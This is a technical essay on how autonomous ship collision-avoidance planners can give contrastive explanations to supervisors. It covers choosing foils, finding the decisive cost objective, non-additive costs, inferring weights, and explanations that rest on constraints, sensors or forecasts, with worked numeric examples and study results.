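If an objective is pivotal, no set of savings can outweigh the disadvantages without it, so it belongs to every sufficient set. The largest saving belongs to the smallest sufficient set because the program starts with it. If any objective is pivotal, the one with the largest saving is pivotal too. The rule of Jose and colleagues therefore doesn't pick an irrelevant objective, but it can leave out others that mattered just as much.

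This omission is misleading when the turn is compared with slowing down, because a supervisor who reads only that the turn reduces collision risk may conclude that slowing down is too dangerous. The turn's advantage in risk is worth 7 and its disadvantages are worth 13, so the planner would have slowed down if risk had been the only objective favoring the turn.

The supervisor may also have information that the planner lacks, such as that the other vessel has just announced a turn. If the planner overestimated the risk of slowing down by more than 2, slowing down had a lower total cost than turning. The planner would have to have overestimated the risk of keeping course by more than 30 for keeping course to have a lower total cost than turning. In the case with a rules cost of 30, no error in the risk of keeping course could change the choice to turn, because the lower rules cost of turning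 alone outweighs its disadvantages. A supervisor who had seen only "collision risk" might wrongly think that the reason for turning had disappeared.

A reasonable compromise for a small display would be to cite only the largest saving if it exceeds all the disadvantages, and otherwise to show the whole smallest sufficient set. This takes one extra comparison, and a planner with seven costs could never produce a very long list. Whether to show the disadvantages too is a separate decision.

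### How finely to divide the objectives

The largest saving also depends on how developers divide the cost function. In the comparison with slowing down, suppose there were two other vessels and the planner recorded a separate risk cost for each, so that the saving of 7 might split into 4 for one vessel and 3 for the other. The saving of 5 on traffic rules would then be the largest, and the explanation would change even though the maneuvers and their total costs stayed the same. The smallest sufficient set would still cover risk, rules and speed, because all the savings are needed to exceed 13.

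In Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it, the usual reward includes a shaping reward, an extra signal that guides the agent while it learns. Juozapaitis and colleagues split this shaping reward into four parts, for the lander's angle, ground contact, distance from the landing pad and speed. In one situation near the pad, they asked why the agent fired the main engine rather than doing nothing. They expected the danger of crashing to be the main reason, but the explanation consisted mostly of the speed and distance parts. If they had not split the shaping reward, they could have seen that it dominated the agent's choice, but not that speed and distance were the main parts responsible.

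Dividing the cost function into more parts gives more specific reasons but makes the cost reduction in each part smaller. Developers should therefore choose the parts before looking at individual explanations, and pick ones that a navigator would recognize as separate concerns.

### Deleting an objective and planning again

One possible test for the decisive objective is to remove one cost from the planner and check whether it still proposes the same maneuver. This differs from comparing two maneuvers because any of the other candidates may then have the lowest total. The table shows the totals from the invented example after each cost is removed.

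| Deleted objective | A: starboard | B: keep course | C: port | D: slow down | New proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 45 | 26 | 17 | A |
| Collision risk | 13 | 5 | 24 | 8 | B |
| Traffic rules | 15 | 40 | 14 | 12 | D |
| Speed deviation | 15 | 45 | 26 | 14 | D |
| Course deviation | 6 | 45 | 18 | 17 | A |
| Course change | 11 | 45 | 22 | 17 | A |

Without the rules cost, the starboard turn still costs less than keeping course (15 versus 40). Rules are therefore not pivotal in that comparison, and all three definitions leave them out. But the ship would no longer turn to starboard, because slowing down would cost only 12 and even the port turn would cost only 14. A supervisor who asked only "why not keep course?" would have no reason to suspect that the traffic rules affected the proposal.

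Deleting an objective changes the proposal exactly when that objective is pivotal against at least one foil in the candidate set. In the example, rules and speed are pivotal against slowing down, and risk is pivotal against both slowing down and keeping course. The program can test a deletion without new simulations if the total cost is the sum of the objectives' costs and the set of maneuvers stays the same. It subtracts the deleted objective's column from the totals and finds the new lowest one. SB-MPC always tests the same list of commands, so deleting a cost doesn't change the candidates. A planner that uses its cost function to search for routes may generate different candidates after a deletion, so it would have to run again.

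If an agent has learned its behavior, deleting an objective usually means training a new agent. The new agent may behave differently both because its objectives differ and because it is less capable. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) address a similar problem in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where they compare a safety-oriented driving agent with one that prefers speed. They separate differences in ability from differences in preference and use only the latter in their explanations.

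Deletion suits a developer who wants to know whether a cost has any effect in an encounter. A supervisor with a particular alternative in mind needs the pairwise comparison. Knowing that the ship would slow down without traffic rules doesn't tell the supervisor why it shouldn't keep its course now.

### Do the costs really add up?

All these calculations assume that the total is a sum of separate costs, and those costs must describe the same future. Juozapaitis and colleagues show what can go wrong when they don't, using an agent in a small grid world with cliffs, monsters, gold and treasure. Standing directly below the treasure, the agent repeatedly moved right into a wall instead of going up. Its learning method estimated each type of reward as if the agent would pursue only that type from then on. After a move to the right, the treasure estimate assumed the agent would go up next, while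 the gold estimate assumed it would go to the gold among the cliffs. Together, these estimates made the useless move look better than taking the treasure.

An explanation based on those estimates would have cited gold the agent was never going to collect. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this with a method that updates every estimate for the action with the best total. They prove that the method converges to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. SB-MPC doesn't have this problem because it computes all its costs from the same simulated trajectory.

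The way SB-MPC combines those costs is more troublesome. In Johansen and colleagues' original formula, collision risk and rule violations count only for the one vessel and the one moment at which their sum is highest. The total for a candidate maneuver *k* is

$$H^k=\max_i\max_t\left(C_i^k(t)\,R_i^k(t)+\kappa_i\,\mu_i^k(t)\right)+f^k+g^k$$

Here *i* is another vessel and *t* is a time in the simulated future. The product of *C* and *R* is the collision risk. The indicator μ is 1 when the maneuver breaks the head-on or crossing rule and 0 otherwise, and κ is the penalty for breaking it. The term *f* contains the penalties for leaving or changing the planned course and speed, and *g* is the penalty for running aground. Both *f* and *g* are simply added to the rest of the cost.

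An invented encounter with two other vessels, X and Y, shows how this affects an explanation. For simplicity, each vessel has only one critical moment.

| Maneuver | Vessel X: risk + rules | Vessel Y: risk + rules | Highest sum | Course costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course | 30 + 0 = 30 | 20 + 15 = 35 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Turn to starboard | 10 + 0 = 10 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 10 | 13 | 23 |

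The turn's total cost is 12 lower than that of keeping course. One way to explain this is to take the risk and rules costs from the vessel with the highest sum of the two, which is Y for keeping course and X for the turn. The turn then lowers the risk cost by 10 and the rules cost by 15, so the explanation cites the traffic rules. Another way is to take the highest risk cost and the highest rules cost separately, even if they come from different vessels. The turn then lowers the risk cost by 20 and the rules cost by 15, so the explanation cites collision risk. These reductions also imply a margin of 22 instead of the true 12.

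Taking both costs from the vessel with the highest sum gives the correct margin, but the pivotal test still fails. The reduction of 15 in the rules cost is larger than the margin of 12, so removing the rules cost should make keeping course the lower-cost option. But vessel X then determines the highest sum for keeping course, which falls only from 35 to 30 and remains above the turn's 23.

Later versions of the planner come closer to a sum. Tengesdal and colleagues add up the collision cost over time for each vessel and then add that vessel's highest rules penalty, so the two costs can be separated exactly when there is a single other vessel. However, their planner adds up collision probabilities from one moment to the next as if they were independent, although two vessels can collide at most once. They call this conservative. Their formula still takes the maximum over vessels, so the problem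 in the table remains in encounters with more than one other vessel.

Jose and colleagues describe their seven costs in words, without formulas, so it isn't clear whether any maximum remains in their version. A maximum would matter most in the two of their four test encounters that involve more than one other vessel. If developers keep the maximum, the safest option is to treat "the most serious encounter" as a single objective. In the example, this objective saves 25 against disadvantages of 13, which gives the correct margin of 12. The explanation could then identify the vessel concerned, but it could no longer show how much of the saving comes from risk and how much from rules.

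Even in an exact sum, one cost can reflect several objectives. In Johansen and colleagues' planner, the traffic rules influence several costs besides the rules penalty. They choose the safe distance partly to meet the requirement to keep well clear, and they penalize course offsets to port more heavily because the rules favor turning to starboard. Suppose the penalty for leaving the course is 9 for a 30-degree turn to starboard and 18 for the same turn to port. If this reduction of 9 were the largest among the costs, the explanation would cite course deviation and give the course offset as its measure. That measure is 30 degrees for both turns, so the supervisor would not learn that the real reason is a traffic rule.

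## Which alternative maneuver should the explanation use?

A useful foil is a maneuver that the supervisor would seriously consider, and preferably one that the planner nearly chose. Almost any proposal looks good beside a bad enough foil. A different foil can also change the reason in the explanation, even when the proposal and all its costs stay the same.

### One proposal, different reasons

The table shows how much the starboard turn A saves over each other maneuver in the invented cost example. A negative number means the foil does better.

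| Foil | Collision risk | Traffic rules | Speed deviation | Course deviation | Course change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: keep course | 38 | 5 | 0 | −9 | −4 | 30 |
| C: turn to port | 0 | 12 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 11 |
| D: slow down | 7 | 5 | 3 | −9 | −4 | 2 |

The turn's largest improvement over keeping course is in collision risk. It has no such advantage over the port turn, because both turns keep the same distance. It scores 12 better than the port turn on traffic rules and 1 worse on course deviation, so traffic rules are the decisive objective under all three definitions. The explanation would then give the supervisor a COLREGs rule number instead of a passing distance.

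Both reasons are true, but they explain different things. The traffic rule explains why the ship should turn to starboard rather than to port, but not why it should turn at all.

### The two foils in the ship study

Jose and colleagues compare each proposal with the nominal trajectory and with a second foil, an alternative maneuver that has a named characteristic, such as a port turn. The program picks the candidate with the lowest total cost among those that have this characteristic. The next table applies their five characteristics to the four maneuvers in the example.

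| Characteristic | Condition | Cheapest match | Objective cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port turn | Course offset to port | C: turn to port | Traffic rules |
| Starboard turn | Course offset to starboard | A, the proposal itself | None |
| Reduced speed | Slower than the proposal | D: slow down | Collision risk |
| Closer to original route | Smaller course offset than the proposal | D: slow down | Collision risk |
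| Farther from original route | Larger course offset than the proposal | None of the four | None |

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) calls "port turn" a partial foil because it describes a set of alternatives. Picking the port turn that scores best on the planner's own objective function is fair to the supervisor's idea, since that turn is harder to beat than a 90-degree one. But the supervisor may judge turns differently from the planner and may have had another port turn in mind.

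The conditions also allow maneuvers the supervisor may not have in mind. A supervisor who asks for something closer to the route may be thinking of a smaller turn, but slowing down without turning also qualifies and scores better in the example. If the proposal is already a starboard turn, the program has to exclude that maneuver before looking for another starboard turn.

All these foils come from SB-MPC's fixed list of candidates. Planners without such a list can produce a foil by planning again under the user's restriction, as in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021).

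### When the comparison starts

Jose and colleagues rerun the planner on simulated future situations until it either adds an offset to the autopilot's course or speed or reaches a time limit. The first offset triggers the explanation, and the program takes the proposal and both foils from the candidate set at that step.

All three trajectories therefore begin at the same future moment. Winikoff similarly requires a valid foil to belong to the same choice as the fact and to be a possible first action there. The supervisor can compare turning with slowing down at that moment, but can't ask why the ship shouldn't turn a minute sooner. A navigator might well ask this, since the COLREGs call for early action. In each earlier run, the planner compared turning with staying on the route and found that staying had the lower cost, so a program could save those costs and use them to answer the question.

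A more serious gap in the trigger is that the supervisor gets an explanation only when the planner adds an offset. If the sensors miss a vessel and the planner wrongly stays on its route, the supervisor gets no explanation, even though one might have exposed the mistake.

### Who picks the foil?

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether someone qualifies for a loan, the foil is the other answer. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) contrasts this with a medical diagnosis, where the foil could be any of the other diagnoses. A planner with 52 candidate maneuvers also has many possible foils, so someone has to choose which one the explanation uses.

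In the ship study, Jose and colleagues drew on discussions with a certified marine officer for their list of characteristics. They chose the characteristic for each scenario by hand, looking for one that a seafarer would be likely to pick, so the study doesn't show how well a program would choose.

The supervisor could also name the foil, which three of the four mariners in the study would have preferred. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that this can shorten the explanation, since the system no longer has to cover every alternative. The supervisor can name another foil after each answer, but may not have time for several rounds of questions when another vessel is a few minutes away.

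A third option is for the system to guess what the supervisor expected. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing the foil in an online experiment with 628 participants. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as a retired 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. For her, a simulated AI recommended pilates, and the explanation compared it with resistance training, which a model trained on other people's answers had predicted many would choose.

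Other groups saw a comparison with a random exercise, a comparison with the exercise they had first chosen, or an explanation of the recommendation with no alternative. One group had no AI. Afterward, everyone answered five more questions without help. The table gives their scores, adjusted for how well they did before the experiment. It also shows how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

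| Foil | Correct answers without help afterward | Followed wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Participant's own choice | 43% | 59% |
| Random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| No foil, recommendation explained alone | 39% | 58% |
| No AI | 32% | Not applicable |

People learned significantly more from explanations with a predicted foil than from explanations with no foil. The predicted foil's advantage over a random foil was only marginally significant, and its advantage over the participant's own choice was not significant. The experiment therefore gives some support for predicting the foil accurately, and no evidence that asking people for their choice first works better. Participants whose own choice served as the foil also felt less competent and less free to decide than those who saw a predicted foil.

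Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the random foil did fairly well because every exercise on the list was reasonable. A ship's candidate maneuvers are less likely to all be reasonable, since they include stopping and reversing at full power. The experiment also measured what crowdworkers learned about exercise, which is quite different from judging a maneuver under time pressure.

### How a weak foil flatters the proposal

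No type of foil helped participants notice the AI's mistakes. On questions where the AI was wrong, people with AI support chose correctly 14 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people without it. Buçinca and colleagues point out that in these cases the foil was even worse than the recommendation. Participants compared two poor options and tended to settle for the better one.

The same thing can happen with a ship. The selection rule needs only one objective on which the proposal does better than the foil, and almost any maneuver meets that condition against some foil. Keeping course has a total cost of 45, by far the highest of the four maneuvers. But its cost for course deviation is 8 lower than the port turn's, so the rule could be used to justify keeping course rather than turning to port. Only the comparison of total costs prevents the planner from proposing this, and that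 comparison is only as reliable as the costs themselves.

A sound proposal can also look more clear-cut than it is. Suppose the display compares the starboard turn only with keeping course, which scores 30 worse, and with the port turn, which scores 11 worse. The supervisor can't see from this that slowing down would have scored only 2 worse.

Restricting foils to Pareto-optimal candidates, which no other candidate matches or beats on every objective, wouldn't solve this, because the port turn's slightly lower course deviation qualifies it. Taking the second-ranked of all 52 candidates wouldn't be enough either, because it may be nearly the same turn as the proposal. A better rule might be to find the highest-ranked foil for each characteristic and show the one with the smallest margin, which in the example is slowing down. If the supervisor has asked about another maneuver, the display could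 show both.

### What several contrasts reveal about the weights

A developer sets a weight for each objective, and the planner's choices limit what those weights can be. Suppose the developer multiplied the weight of course deviation by *w* and left everything else alone. The starboard turn would then cost 6 + 9*w*, and the planner would prefer it to the three foils only if

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{slow down:}\quad & 6+9w<17 &&\Rightarrow\quad w<11/9\approx 1.22\\
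\text{keep course:}\quad & 6+9w<45 &&\Rightarrow\quad w<39/9\approx 4.33\\
\text{turn to port:}\quad & 6+9w<18+8w &&\Rightarrow\quad w<12
\end{aligned}$$

The comparison with the port turn gives only a loose limit on this weight, which could be almost 12 times as large without making the port turn preferable to the proposed turn. The comparison with slowing down shows that an increase of a little over 22 percent would change the proposal. It also gives the tightest limit on each of the other four weights. For example, the ship would slow down instead of turning if the weight of collision risk fell below about 71 percent of its current value.

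A small margin alone doesn't guarantee a tight limit. If the fact is worse than the foil by *d*<sub>f</sub> on an objective, the weight of that objective can grow by a factor of up to

$$1+\frac{m}{d_f}$$

before the foil becomes cheaper. The port turn has a smaller margin *m* than keeping course, 11 rather than 30. But the starboard turn is worse than the port turn by only 1 on course deviation, so the limit is looser.

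These limits also assume that the other weights stay fixed. If the weight of collision risk doubled, the planner would still choose the starboard turn over slowing down until *w* reached 2. Multiplying all the weights by the same number would not change the planner's choices, so those choices can reveal only the ratios between the weights.

Calculating such limits requires every cost for both maneuvers. The display by Jose and colleagues shows one measure per comparison, so a supervisor can only draw a rougher conclusion, such as that the planner will leave the route to avoid passing at 140 meters.

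### Working backward from decisions to objectives

Inverse optimization is the general study of this problem. It reverses ordinary optimization by starting with decisions and looking for objectives that would make them best. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes the earliest approach, which uses the same kind of inequalities. A decision is optimal if it scores at least as well as every feasible alternative, so each alternative adds one condition. Many problems have too many alternatives to list, and researchers have found other ways to express the conditions. SB-MPC has only 51 foils, so a program can list them all.

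These conditions rarely single out one set of weights. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) studies linear problems in which someone makes the same decision repeatedly, such as a patient with hypertension who records their meals for months. It shows that the objectives compatible with the best decision almost always form a full-dimensional cone, so each weight can change slightly without changing the decision. More records give a better estimate of the diet the patient is aiming for, with a bound on the average error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. But more records don't make the cone smaller, because the patient is still making the same decision.

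One can still pick a set of weights from the cone, such as the set closest to an earlier estimate. This can be good enough in practice. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2018) describes earlier work in cancer therapy that inferred the weights of known medical criteria from a single noisy observation. The inferred weights led to clinically acceptable treatments.

More foils for the same starboard turn are subject to the limit that Ahmadi and colleagues describe, because all 51 inequalities follow from the turn having the lowest total. A different decision can add new information. Suppose that in an earlier run, with the other vessel farther away, keeping course had a total of 14, the same starboard turn had a total of 15, including 9 for course deviation, and the planner kept its course. Then 6 + 9*w* must be greater than 14, so *w* must be greater than about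 0.89. Together with the comparison with slowing down, this puts *w* between about 0.89 and 1.22.

### Can a learner recover the objectives from pairs of trajectories?

Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested this with a neural network in place of a person. They used a small grid world representing a burning building, with seven people to rescue and a fire extinguisher. An agent produced 1,000 demonstrations, and a learning program inferred a reward function from them. The network then had to learn that function from explanations.

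Each explanation consisted of two short trajectories from the same starting situation and the average reward the function gave each. The network trained on 800 of these pairs. It received 46 features of the trajectories, such as the agent's average distance from the extinguisher, and had to predict the rewards of trajectories it had not seen.

The network's predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so they accounted for at most about 36 percent of the variation. The pairs therefore conveyed only part of the reward function. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the network may have had too few examples, the 46 features may have left out relevant information, or the function itself may have been noisy.

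The network learned much less with random foils than with foils chosen by a search algorithm. But the random foils were also longer, averaging 7.4 steps compared with 2.8 for the best algorithm, and they started later, when rewards varied less. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of how the foils were chosen.

The search algorithms scored foils on six criteria, including similarity to the original trajectory and a large difference in reward. Of the six weights, the one on difference in reward was most strongly associated with how much the network learned. The appendix to *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* reports that foils with larger differences in reward tended to resemble the original less. But giving weight to similarity also helped the network learn, and the most informative of the 30 sets of weights gave each of these two criteria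 a weight of about 0.98 out of a possible 1.

Large differences in reward helped the network because it received both rewards as numbers, and these differences gave it a wider range of values to learn from. This is consistent with the ship example, where the near tie was the most informative. Someone who knows only that the planner chose one maneuver over another learns more from a close decision, because a large margin is compatible with many different weights.

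Wehner and colleagues tested only one reward function in one environment, and they did not test people. They expect people to need simpler comparisons than the network did, since a person can consider only a few features at once. People would also see fewer examples. The ship display shows two comparisons per maneuver, so a supervisor would have to watch 400 maneuvers to see as many comparisons as the network did.

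## When is the reason something other than an objective?

A lower cost explains the choice of a maneuver only if the planner was able to choose the foil, evaluated it, and had correct information about both maneuvers. If the foil would have run aground or the planner never simulated it, "the proposal costs less" may be false or irrelevant. If the sensors missed a vessel, the explanation correctly describes the planner's calculation, but the calculation is wrong.

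### Five kinds of reason

*Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) classifies the possible answers to "why trajectory A rather than B?". It covers motion planners, which work out how a robot should move its arms or body to reach a goal. These planners look for the trajectory that minimizes an objective function while satisfying a set of constraints. The table lists the paper's five kinds of reason and adds a ship equivalent for each.

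| Reason | Robot | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The user's path has a higher cost. | Keeping course carries more collision risk. |
| Constraint | The user's path would hit an object. | The turn would cross water the planner must avoid. |
| Algorithm settings | The planner needed five more seconds. | The planner only tests turns in steps of 15 degrees. |
| Design | The robot's arm is too short. | The ship turns too slowly. |
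| Environment | Something occupies the area. | A shoal lies beside the route. |

These categories overlap. If a table blocks a robot's way, the reason could be the constraint against collisions, the robot's width or the table's position. The most useful answer depends on what the listener can change. An engineer might redesign the robot, while someone in the room could move the table. A ship's supervisor can't redesign the ship or move an obstacle in a few minutes but can choose another maneuver, so the supervisor most needs to know whether that maneuver was possible and whether the planner evaluated it.

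The classification has no category for wrong information about the surroundings. This is a serious omission for a ship, because its planner depends on sensors and on forecasts of what other vessels will do.

### From the user's path to an answer

Brandão and colleagues built one of their two prototypes on Trajopt, a planner that starts from a rough trajectory, the initialization, and improves it step by step. Trajopt can get stuck at a local minimum, where no small change helps although a very different trajectory would be better. The user may therefore have thought of a better path than the planner found. The prototype answers a question about such a path as follows:

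1. The user draws trajectory B by setting a few waypoints, and the program fills in the points between them.
2. The program checks B against every constraint. If B satisfies them all, it becomes the comparison trajectory, C.
3. If B breaks a constraint, the program starts from B and searches for a feasible trajectory nearby, which becomes C. Brandão and colleagues call this a clarification.
4. The program compares the costs of A and C. If A costs less, it gives that as the reason. If B was infeasible, it first asks whether the user meant C.
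5. If A doesn't cost less, the program answers that the planner would have needed an initialization closer to C.

In step 3, the program minimizes the cost *J* plus a penalty for moving away from B, subject to all the constraints:

$$\xi_C=\underset{\xi}{\arg\min}\;J(\xi)+\alpha\sum_t\lVert\xi(t)-\xi_B(t)\rVert^2$$

Here ξ(*t*) is the robot's position at time *t*, and α determines how much closeness to B matters. With a small α, C may end up far from what the user had in mind. With a large α, C stays close to B even where a slightly different path would do much better on the robot's objectives, which makes A look better than it should.

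The program also leaves out of the message which constraint B broke, though it has this information. It doesn't test the claim in step 5 by running the planner again from C.

### Four demonstrations on a simulated robot

Brandão and colleagues tried their methods on a simulated Toyota service robot. In the first demonstration, the robot had to grasp a handle, and a hypothetical user asked why it didn't approach from the front. The user's suggested path caused a small collision with an object behind the robot. The program found a similar collision-free path and gave the explanation that the original plan had a lower cost.

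In the second demonstration, the robot couldn't reach a water tap under a limit on how far it could move between waypoints. The program solved the problem again with different combinations of constraints and found that the robot would succeed if the limit were removed and the target were moved 0.15 meters. The number of combinations doubles with every added constraint, so this approach suits only short lists of constraints.

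In the third, the planner failed to move the robot's arm from above a table to below it because its initialization was a straight line. The program tried random initializations until one worked, then reported that the straight line had led to a local minimum.

The fourth used a different planner, BIT*, which samples possible positions at random and keeps improving its path until time runs out. After 10 seconds, it had found a path to a shelf. The user asked why the robot didn't go around the left side of the table. The program ran the planner for longer and got a path close to the user's after about 30 seconds. Its answer was that the planner would have found this path if given 30 seconds. Citing an objective would have been wrong, because the planner had not rejected the user's path for doing worse on one.

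A single run doesn't establish that 30 seconds is enough, because the planner samples at random. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) reports 100 runs of each of two planners, with 30 seconds per run. One found a valid plan in 11 percent of its runs and the other in all of them. The successful planner keeps more partial trajectories, so it can get through a passage that the other tends to miss. A better explanation than "it needed more time" would give the share of repeated runs that succeed within the time limit, since the planner may have discarded the partial path it needed.

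### What the roboticists' ratings can show

Brandão and colleagues described the four problems and their explanations to 29 roboticists, who had a median of four years' experience in motion planning. The median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for every explanation. The same roboticists rated how well the planners they already used explain failures, and the median was 4, the neutral score.

These scores don't provide a fair comparison. Participants gave the 4 to various planners' failure messages in general, and the 6s to examples that the researchers chose, two of which weren't failures. They also didn't have to repair a planner or predict its next path, so the survey can't show whether they understood it better. They had no way to discover that an explanation was false, and none of them were lay users.

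In their comments, three participants wanted the time-budget explanation to include the reason the other path takes longer to find, such as a narrow passage. Three others thought the planner should have tried several initializations by default, which would have made the third explanation unnecessary. One participant asked whether users should see a single way to make a failed task possible or all of them.

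### A maneuver the planner never tried

Jose and colleagues take every foil from the candidate set, but a foil from outside it can have a lower cost-function value than the proposal. In the crossing encounter, the supervisor might ask why the ship should turn 30 degrees to starboard rather than 27. A 27-degree turn would give a CPA of about 501 meters, just over the safe distance of 500. If the cost function included only collision risk and the penalty for leaving the course, its value would be 19 percent lower for the 27-degree turn.

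A truthful answer to "Why 30 degrees rather than 27?" would be that the planner tests turns only in steps of 15 degrees, and that 27 degrees would have been slightly better by its cost function. The difference hardly matters at sea, but an explanation claiming that 30 degrees had the lower cost would be false.

The program should simulate the maneuver the supervisor asked about, which takes only one more simulation, rather than replace it with the nearest candidate. The nearest candidate to 27 degrees is the proposal itself, which leaves nothing to compare. The nearest to 20 degrees is 15 degrees, which gives a CPA of about 340 meters instead of 410 and makes the supervisor's idea look more dangerous than it is. If the supervisor's maneuver scores worse than the proposal, the program can cite the objective responsible, as long as it adds that the planner had not considered the maneuver before.

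A planner can also have a good maneuver among its candidates and still choose a bad one. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes a driving planner that generates 60 candidate trajectories and ranks them. In some of its failures, most of the candidates were feasible but the planner ranked an unsafe one highest. Counting the feasible candidates distinguishes this ranking error from a failure to generate any good ones, and more candidates would help only with the second problem.

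### A maneuver that runs aground

A constraint can rule out a maneuver that has a lower cost than the proposal. In the invented cost table, suppose the starboard turn would cross a shoal and the planner forbids this. It then proposes slowing down, although slowing down has a cost of 17 and the turn has a cost of 15. If the supervisor asks why the ship shouldn't turn, the selection rule would still pick course deviation, because slowing down's cost on that objective is 9 lower. The explanation would read "stays closer to the route", which is true, but the planner ruled out the turn because of the shoal.

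The true reason is that the turn would run the ship aground, and the explanation should ideally include the place and time. A program can avoid the mistake by checking the constraints before it compares costs. It should also check that the proposal's total cost is lower than the foil's.

Whether the reason is an objective depends on how the planner handles shallow water. Johansen and colleagues use electronic chart data to penalize grounding, so a shoal appears as a large cost that the selection rule can select. Jose and colleagues tested a version without this penalty. Near a shoal, that planner could propose running aground, and the explanation could cite low collision risk.

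*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) instead treats shallow water as a constraint. To keep the calculation fast, its planner approximates irregular shallow areas with circles; one test used eight circles for three areas. If a circle extends over deeper water, the planner may exclude a safe maneuver. The accurate explanation would then be that the maneuver enters an area the planner treats as shallow, and the supervisor could check the depth on the chart.

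For a longer route, the supervisor may need to know which part is impossible. The thesis *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) identifies the segment that makes a user's expected plan infeasible. It finds a minimal set of conditions that can't all hold together, so removing any one of them would resolve the contradiction.

A failed search does not prove that no route exists, since it may have missed one. *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* (2026) looks for obstacle boundaries that separate the start from the goal, so that every path between them would have to cross one. Finding such boundaries proves that no collision-free path exists and identifies the obstacles responsible. Other methods calculate the fewest obstacles to remove, or the shortest distance to move them, to open a path. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach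 for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) notes that the removal calculation becomes intractable with many obstacles.

A search limit can also be mistaken for a fact about the surroundings. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) explains why a task is impossible by finding places that every plan would have to visit. In one example, two of these places are unavoidable only because the search stops at paths of length 12. An explanation that omits this limit would wrongly imply that no path avoids them.

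### A vessel the sensors missed

An undetected vessel adds nothing to the cost of either maneuver, so comparing the costs can't reveal it. Suppose an undetected fishing boat would have added 6 to the risk cost of the starboard turn and 1 to that of slowing down. The totals should have been 21 for the turn and 18 for slowing down, which makes slowing down the better choice. The planner would still propose the turn, and the explanation would give its advantage in collision risk as 7 when it was really only 2.

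A program can't name a vessel it hasn't detected. The strongest accurate explanation it can give is therefore "Considering only the vessels the system has detected, the turn has less collision risk." It should then list those vessels so that the supervisor can compare the list with the radar or the view from the bridge. The display by Jose and colleagues has such a list, but their simulations gave the planner the exact positions of the other vessels, so the study didn't test whether mariners would notice a vessel missing from the list.

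An explanation is better at exposing a false detection. If it reads "passes the other vessel at 540 meters instead of 140" and there is no other vessel, the supervisor can see that something is wrong.

Researchers can measure the effect of sensor errors in simulation, where they know the true positions. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) built a maritime traffic simulator that adds noise and other errors to the true situation before passing it to a collision avoidance system. They vary the errors and measure how well the system performs. Researchers could use the same setup to measure how often an explanation cites a different objective when the errors are removed.

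Another approach is to keep the perception system and replace the planner. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) did this with UniAD, a learned driving system that hit a car in 182 simulated runs. In 31 of them, a conventional planner using the same perception system completed the route, so the paper attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. Perception didn't necessarily cause the other 151, because the conventional planner also makes mistakes. For example, it drives off more slowly and sometimes gets hit by a car that UniAD would already have passed.

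### A vessel that doesn't do what the planner predicted

A wrong forecast affects the costs of both maneuvers and can reverse the reason for choosing one of them. The table shows the CPA in the crossing encounter for three possible actions by the other vessel, assuming both vessels turn immediately.

| Other vessel | Ship keeps course | Ship turns 30 degrees to starboard |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps course | 140 m | 540 m |
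| Turns 30 degrees to starboard | 540 m | 900 m |
| Turns 30 degrees to port | 270 m | 140 m |

If the other vessel turns to port, the starboard turn brings the ship closer to it than keeping course would. A truthful explanation therefore includes the forecast: "Turning takes the ship past the other vessel at 540 meters instead of 140 if that vessel keeps its course and speed." The supervisor can then watch for a change in the other vessel's course or speed, or call it by radio.

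When a planner considers several forecasts, the reason for a maneuver may be something that never happens. Johansen and colleagues simulated a ship that one vessel was overtaking while another crossed from starboard. With straight-line forecasts, the ship would have made a series of course changes. When the planner also allowed for the other vessels turning to starboard, the ship slowed down for a while and then changed course once. An explanation of the slower speed should mention that the other vessels might have turned. *Risk-based Traffic Rules Compliant Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Ships*, a thesis on a later version of the planner, estimates the probability of several maneuvers by each nearby vessel, so an explanation could also include these probabilities.

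After an encounter, an investigator can check whether a wrong forecast changed the decision. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, do this for robots and cars by scoring every candidate again, using what the other road users actually did. In terms of costs, the regret is

$$\text{regret}=\phi(S_{\text{actual}},\tau^*)-\min_{\tau}\phi(S_{\text{actual}},\tau)$$

A regret of zero means that no other candidate would have been better, however wrong the forecast was. In one example, a car wrongly predicts that parked cars will turn, but the error doesn't affect its driving. In another, a car crashes because it wrongly predicts that a stopped truck will move.

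Regret scores can be misleading when compared across different situations. The truck crash scored 11.4, while an unnecessary swerve at an intersection scored 11.7. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert the scores into probabilities, 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve. Both measures hold the other road users' behavior fixed. At sea, the other vessel may have turned only because the ship did, so its recorded track doesn't show what it would have done if the ship had kept its course.

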